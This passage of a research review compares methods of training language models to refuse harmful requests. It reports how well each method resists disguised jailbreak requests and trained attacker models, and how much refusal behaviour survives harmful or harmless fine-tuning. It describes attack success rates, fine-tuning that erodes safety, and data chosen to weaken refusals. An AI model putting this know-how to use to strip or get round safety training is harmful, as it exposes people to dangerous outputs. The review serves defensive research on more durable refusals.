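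Training on disguised requests made the models much more robust with both imitation and DPO, and neither method was consistently better. This supports the coverage view. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because activation matching also used disguised requests, and more than half of the attacks still worked on each of the three models. Even the two kinds of imitation differed by 30 points on the smallest model.

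Irpan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on plain requests alone, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice at refusing. Wang and colleagues' results make that less likely, since a larger set of plain refusals left their model more vulnerable to role-play. The tests also included some kinds of disguise from the training data, so the rates don't show how well the refusals transfer to new ones.

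Over-refusal also rose, probably because the training included no harmless requests. The last column of the table is based on only 105 prompts, but the drops for DPO and for copying the model's own refusals are too large to be chance.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, kept the coverage the same and changed how the model learned from it. Both of their methods used the same 100 harmful requests, each with disguised versions. One copied fixed refusals, as in Irpan and colleagues' simplest version. In the other, the model wrote its own answer to the disguised request, and a frozen copy that saw only the plain request judged each token:

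δ = ln P_model(token | disguised request) − ln P_copy(token | plain request)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. Training lowers δ on average. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 after a disguised request, while the copy gives it 0.01 after the plain one. Then δ is ln(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model gives "Sorry" 0.1 and the copy gives it 0.9, δ is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Like outcome-based training, this method trains the model on its own answers, but it doesn't need an outside grader.

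On a fixed set of disguised requests, the two methods were nearly equal:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Copying fixed refusals | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Learning from its own answers | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Han and colleagues found a difference when they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Before consistency training, the attacks succeeded on an average of 97% of requests. After training on fixed refusals, they succeeded on about 12% for the smaller Qwen model and 4% for the larger, whereas after training on the model's own answers, they succeeded on 0% and 1%. The attacker was trained for a limited time, so one trained for longer might do better against both defenses.

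The two methods made GPT-OSS about equally safe, but training it to copy fixed refusals reduced its accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability. A defense that damages the model this much is hardly successful, even if few attacks get through.

This is better evidence for an effect of the training method than ORPO's lead in Nguyen and colleagues' study, because both models learned from the same pairs of requests. But the effect was fairly small. Against the stronger attacker, either method removed most of the vulnerability, and the two differed by only a few points. In these experiments, coverage seems to have determined whether a model could resist disguised requests at all, and the method affected how well its refusals held against someone searching for the remaining gaps.

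### Why deployed models can't settle the question

Comparing commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, although these models are much larger than the ones in these experiments. Their developers combine several training methods. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the whole family with safe completions, which involve both imitation and reinforcement learning, so a comparison of two GPT-5 models isn't a comparison of training methods. GPT-5 and another company's model differ in base model, data and many other ways.

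External filters add another problem. If a filter blocks requests independently of the model's own decision, the measured attack success is

share of requests that pass the filter × share of those that the model answers

Take two systems with the same measured result:

| | Requests that pass the filter | Of those, answered by the model | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 10% | 40% | 4% |
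| System B | 100% | 4% | 4% |

System A's model is ten times as likely to answer a harmful request that reaches it, but an outside tester would see no difference. Filters also react to wording. Those around o1 blocked far fewer past-tense requests than present-tense ones, so even a difference in refusal rates between plain and reframed requests may come from the filter rather than the model's refusal training.

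Developers can also change these systems without announcing every detail. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, persuasive rewordings worked more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against Claude Fable 5. This helps someone choose which model to deploy, but it doesn't show whether the difference came from the training method, the examples, the base model or the filters. Only the developer could find out, by retraining the same model with one stage changed and testing it with the filters off.

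## Whether refusals survive further training

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own work, using data such as legal questions, customer messages or math problems. This can weaken the model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. How much they weaken could depend on how the model was first trained to refuse, or on the method of the later training. An experiment that varies only the later method can't show whether the original method matters.

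### Harmful and harmless fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning trains the model to answer requests it should refuse, while harmless fine-tuning trains it on ordinary tasks and may weaken refusals by accident.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested both kinds on the same models. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model by imitation on ordinary conversations and varied the number of safety examples in the mix. Then they trained each version further. These are the rates of harmful answers:

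| Safety examples | Before further training | After 100 harmful examples | After 52,000 general instructions | After 16,000 dialogue summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 7,700 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The model with the most safety training started 60 points below the model with none. Fine-tuning on harmful data cut that lead to 11 points, and fine-tuning on the two harmless datasets cut it to 23 and 26. The model with 1,000 safety examples had no lead left after fine-tuning on the general instructions. All four versions were trained by imitation, so the amount of safety data alone can make a large difference to how much of the refusal behavior survives further training.

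Harmless examples can do as much damage as harmful ones. Hsiung and colleagues also picked 100 harmless examples from the general instructions, all of them requests for lists. Training on these raised the best-protected model's rate to 69.7%, slightly more than the harmful examples did.

Choosing harmless fine-tuning examples carefully can reduce the loss of refusals without preventing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had given no harmful answers to a set of plain requests. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients least resembled those of harmful training. The model then gave harmful answers 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

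### Learning a stock refusal like any other string

Fine-tuning changes the first few words of an answer most, which partly explains why refusals are so easy to lose. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest that refusals are also easy to lose because they are so formulaic. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses. Zhang and colleagues call a stock refusal an outlier because the original model was unlikely to write it and because it hardly depends on the request.

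To see how models learn such refusals, the researchers trained them on harmful instructions paired with either a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence about something unrelated, or a safe response written for that request. The rest of the data was harmless instructions. Within about 100 steps, the models learned to reproduce both fixed answers almost perfectly, even for harmful requests they had not seen. They never matched the individually written responses as closely, which is unsurprising because the test measured overlap with one exact wording.

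So a model can learn a stock refusal in much the same way as an arbitrary sentence. It may still have learned something about harm, because it has to work out which requests to refuse. The experiment didn't test how it does that.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of answer would push on the model's weights. They took four harmful prompts and computed the gradient for the last part of Llama-3-8B, which turns activations into token scores:

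| Example answer | Size of gradient | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response written for the request | 7.3 | −0.05 | 1.2 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.2 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Arbitrary string | 54.4 | 0.30 | 7.1 |
| Fixed refusal | 58.6 | 1 | 6.7 |

The fixed refusal and the arbitrary string produced gradients of similar size and partly similar direction. The gradient for the individually written response was an eighth as large, because the model already gave that response a fairly high probability. Adding the same explanation to every refusal gave a result in between, so an explanation has its full effect only if it fits the request.

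This is a small measurement, and the answers differed in length as well as content. Long answers contain many easily predicted tokens, which lowers their average loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and likelihood under the original model.

### How much safety the models lost

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with natural ones. For imitation training, they have a chat model analyze why each request is harmful and write a response based on that analysis. They first make the chat model less likely to give stock refusals, which would otherwise open 94% of its answers.

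They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer before and after the second stage. The last column is the share of non-harmful answers that remained, or (100 − rate after) / (100 − rate before):

| | Before → after | Increase in points | Safety kept |
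| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model's usual answers | 46.5% → 63.8% | 17.3 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural refusals | 28.8% → 58.7% | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, stock refusals | 23.9% → 86.5% | 62.6 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, a chat model's usual answers | 18.3% → 73.2% | 54.9 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, natural refusals | 10.5% → 70.1% | 59.6 | 33% |
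| Llama-3-8B, stock refusals | 41.9% → 79.8% | 38.0 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, a chat model's usual answers | 37.7% → 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural refusals | 35.1% → 60.6% | 25.5 | 61% |

After further training, every model was safer with natural refusals than with stock refusals, by 16 to 19 points. It is less certain that natural refusals were more durable. Compared with stock refusals, the rise in harmful answers was clearly smaller on Llama, about the same on Mistral and larger on Qwen, where the natural version was safer at the end because it had been safer before the further training.

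Comparing increases is a little unfair to natural refusals, though, because a model that starts out safer has more safety to lose. In an extreme case, a version of Llama was trained on stock refusals that interrupt harmful text, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training. Its rate rose by less than 5 points, from 77.4% to 82.0%, but it was hardly safe to begin with. On all three models, natural refusals preserved a larger share of the initial safety than stock ones did. But on Qwen, a chat model's usual answers preserved the largest share, so more natural refusals aren't always more durable.

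The result on Llama also held for a different kind of harmless training. After training on about 7,500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, the version trained with stock refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%, while the version trained with natural refusals went from 67.7% to 34.2%. Greater general caution doesn't explain the advantage, because the two versions refused about the same share of XSTest's safe prompts before the further training (9.2% with stock refusals and 9.6% with natural ones).

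The models all had the same training algorithm and loss but learned from different text, and the difference in text was enough to change how safe they were after further training.

### Natural answers in preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tried the same idea with DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each request from the model itself and preferred one that was both safe and helpful. The comparison models learned from the original pairs in a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. All of them then went through harmless imitation training:

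| | Original pairs | Natural pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

The models trained on natural pairs again ended safer, but by just 2 to 4 points, and only Mistral's rate rose less than it had with the original pairs. The benefit may have been smaller partly because the original preferred answers were written by another language model and weren't stock refusals. The two sets of pairs therefore probably differed less than the two kinds of refusal in the imitation experiment.

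Another test on Alpaca-7B better isolated the effect of the choice of preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues drew safe answers from the same pool each time and selected them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means that the answer was more likely under the original model. Training on the lowest-perplexity answers gave a rate of 14.8%, which rose to 58.6% after further training. Training on the highest-perplexity answers gave a model that was slightly safer at first, at 12.9%, but about 7 points worse after further training, at 65.8%.

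Perplexity is still only a rough predictor of the loss of safety. In the imitation experiments, the correlation between the two was 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 when Zhang and colleagues pooled the results.

### Imitation and DPO before identical training

To learn whether the original training method matters, researchers need to teach refusals in different ways and then apply the same further training. There appears to be no study that does this for all four methods. Guo and colleagues come closest, with imitation and DPO. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. These are the attack success rates:

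| Extra refusal training | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Imitation, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Imitation, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

All three versions with extra training initially had perfect scores, so those scores couldn't predict which would do better later. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the DPO version scored between the two imitation versions, which were 26 points apart. After 5,000 examples, the DPO version and the version trained on the larger imitation set scored almost the same. The choice of imitation data therefore mattered more than the choice between imitation and DPO.

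The comparison is limited because Meta had already trained this model to refuse, partly with preference optimization, so neither method taught refusals from scratch. The DPO run also used different data and a much lower learning rate. The further training was harsh enough that 100 examples cut the larger imitation version's score on a general-knowledge test from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guo and colleagues also note that they didn't test RLHF with PPO, which might produce more or less durable refusals.

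Their results fit the view that the text of a refusal matters more than the algorithm used to train it, but they don't prove it, because no one has trained on both stock and natural refusals with both imitation and DPO. On Mistral, Zhang and colleagues' natural refusals ended at nearly the same level after imitation (70.1%) and DPO (71.3%), but one run started from a base model and the other from a chat model.

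### Lost refusals or a broken connection

Guo and colleagues think that imitation and DPO fail alike because harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but breaks the connection to refusing. Part of their argument concerns how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a small change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new answers to harmful requests is approximately

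½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes the sensitivity in every direction. If λ is its largest eigenvalue, a change of length d can produce a divergence of at most about ½λd². Refusal training made λ roughly 100 times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made it 11.2 times larger in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times in a similar test of science knowledge.

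However, Guo and colleagues estimated F from the gradients of example refusals, and Zhang and colleagues' table shows that unlikely answers tend to have large gradients. The estimate could therefore have increased just because refusals had become less likely, in which case the increase would be a result of the damage rather than an explanation for it.

How easily refusals recover is better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. We would expect this if the model still recognized harm and only had to relearn to refuse when it did. But models can also learn stock refusals quickly from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse would help distinguish the two explanations.

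*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also found little difference between training methods inside the model. It analyzed how safety and other abilities overlap in the weights, then repeated the analysis on a small Llama model trained with DPO and found much the same geometry.

### Three methods in an artificial language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found larger differences between methods. They trained a tiny transformer (about 3 million parameters) on an artificial language in which each input combines operations with the text they apply to. An operation could be safe with one text and unsafe with another, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". For unsafe combinations, the model had to output a special null token instead of the result.

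They compared imitation, DPO and unlearning, which adds a direct penalty for the unsafe answer y⁻ to the imitation loss:

L_unlearning = −ln P(y⁺ | x) + γ ln P(y⁻ | x)

All three methods taught the model to output the null token on at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe inputs. The differences appeared when Jain and colleagues used artificial versions of known attacks. This table shows how accurately the model carried out the instructions, so lower is safer:

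| | Safe and unsafe operations together | Safe and unsafe text together | Operations missing from safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

DPO and unlearning resisted the first attack much better, even though the correct refusal was the same null token in every case. So the training method can matter even when the refusal text stays the same. But none of the methods protected much against the other two attacks, and DPO's figure for the first attack rose to 56.1% with a lower learning rate.

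Inside the model, safety training made a small change to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. If W is a layer's weights before safety training and ΔW is the change, then

W(α) = W + αΔW

gives the original layer when α is 0 and the safety-trained one when α is 1. Setting α above 1 made the imitation-trained model more robust without harming its performance on safe inputs. Imitation had apparently changed the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. Some of DPO's advantage may therefore come from making a stronger change rather than a different kind of change.

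Further training could weaken refusals by partly undoing ΔW, and a larger change might take longer to undo. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, because all their attacks changed the input, not the trained weights.

### The method of the later training

In their comparison of six objectives, Vennemeyer and colleagues varied only the later training. Every model already refused harmful requests at the start, so the study does not test how the refusals were first learned. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on math problems, averaged over all amounts of training and five kinds of attack, with 95% confidence intervals:

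| Objective for the later training | How it works | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Copies the correct answer | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | Compares preferred and rejected answers | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| ORPO | Combines imitation with a comparison | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a token that marks the desired behavior | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Explicitly asks for bad behavior in some prompts | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
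| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes distance from the original model | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

The objectives gave similar results with little training, but from about 200,000 tokens, vulnerability to attack rose fastest with imitation and DPO and stayed lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, attacks on the ORPO model succeeded 8.7% of the time, but the model solved only 60.0% of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, attacks succeeded slightly more often (9.3%), but the model solved 73.5% of the math problems.

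The pattern is less clear in the averages, where imitation has the second-lowest rate in the table and its interval overlaps with ORPO's. Averaging over small amounts of training may hide a later rise, in which case the best objective depends on how long the training lasts. For engineering, law and cybersecurity, all six averages fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with intervals of nearly 2 points on either side, so those results don't support any ranking.

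The objectives also used somewhat different training data. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO, while ordinary imitation used no rejected answers. ORPO may owe some of its advantage to these unsafe examples, but they can't be sufficient to produce it, because DPO used them too.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning with ORPO eroded safety more, on average, than ordinary imitation training that updated all of the model's weights. An objective like this, which learns efficiently from comparisons, can strengthen or remove refusals, depending on which answers the trainer prefers.

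Whether refusals survive seems to depend more on how much of the model the later training can change than on the objective. Guo and colleagues repeated their harmless fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After 100 examples, the attack success rate for the larger imitation version was 11.0% with LoRA, compared with 59.6% when they trained all the weights. After 5,000 examples, it was 31.2%, compared with 67.6%. These gaps are much larger than the gap between DPO and that imitation version. Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which may be one reason their rates were so low.

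### Refusals with earlier roots

The evidence is stronger that the stage at which a model learns about safety affects how much of that safety survives further training. *Safety Pretraining* tested a tag that marks potentially unsafe text. When the tag was part of pretraining, the attack success rate after harmless training on GSM8K was about 8%, much lower than when the tag was first introduced during instruction training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that some of this durability can pass to another model. A standard 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from a safety-pretrained teacher retained more of its safety after training on GSM8K than one that had only ordinary safety training.

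These comparisons test when a model learns rather than which of the four post-training methods it learns from, but their design would suit that question too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety data enters pretraining, then gives every model the same instruction training and one pass through GSM8K, with safety tests after each stage. Researchers could instead keep pretraining fixed and vary the refusal method, using the same harmful requests and, as far as possible, the same refusal text. They would need to report the starting and final levels and over-refusal for each model. They would also need to repeat the test with harmful examples in place of GSM8K, because a refusal that survives training on math problems may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.
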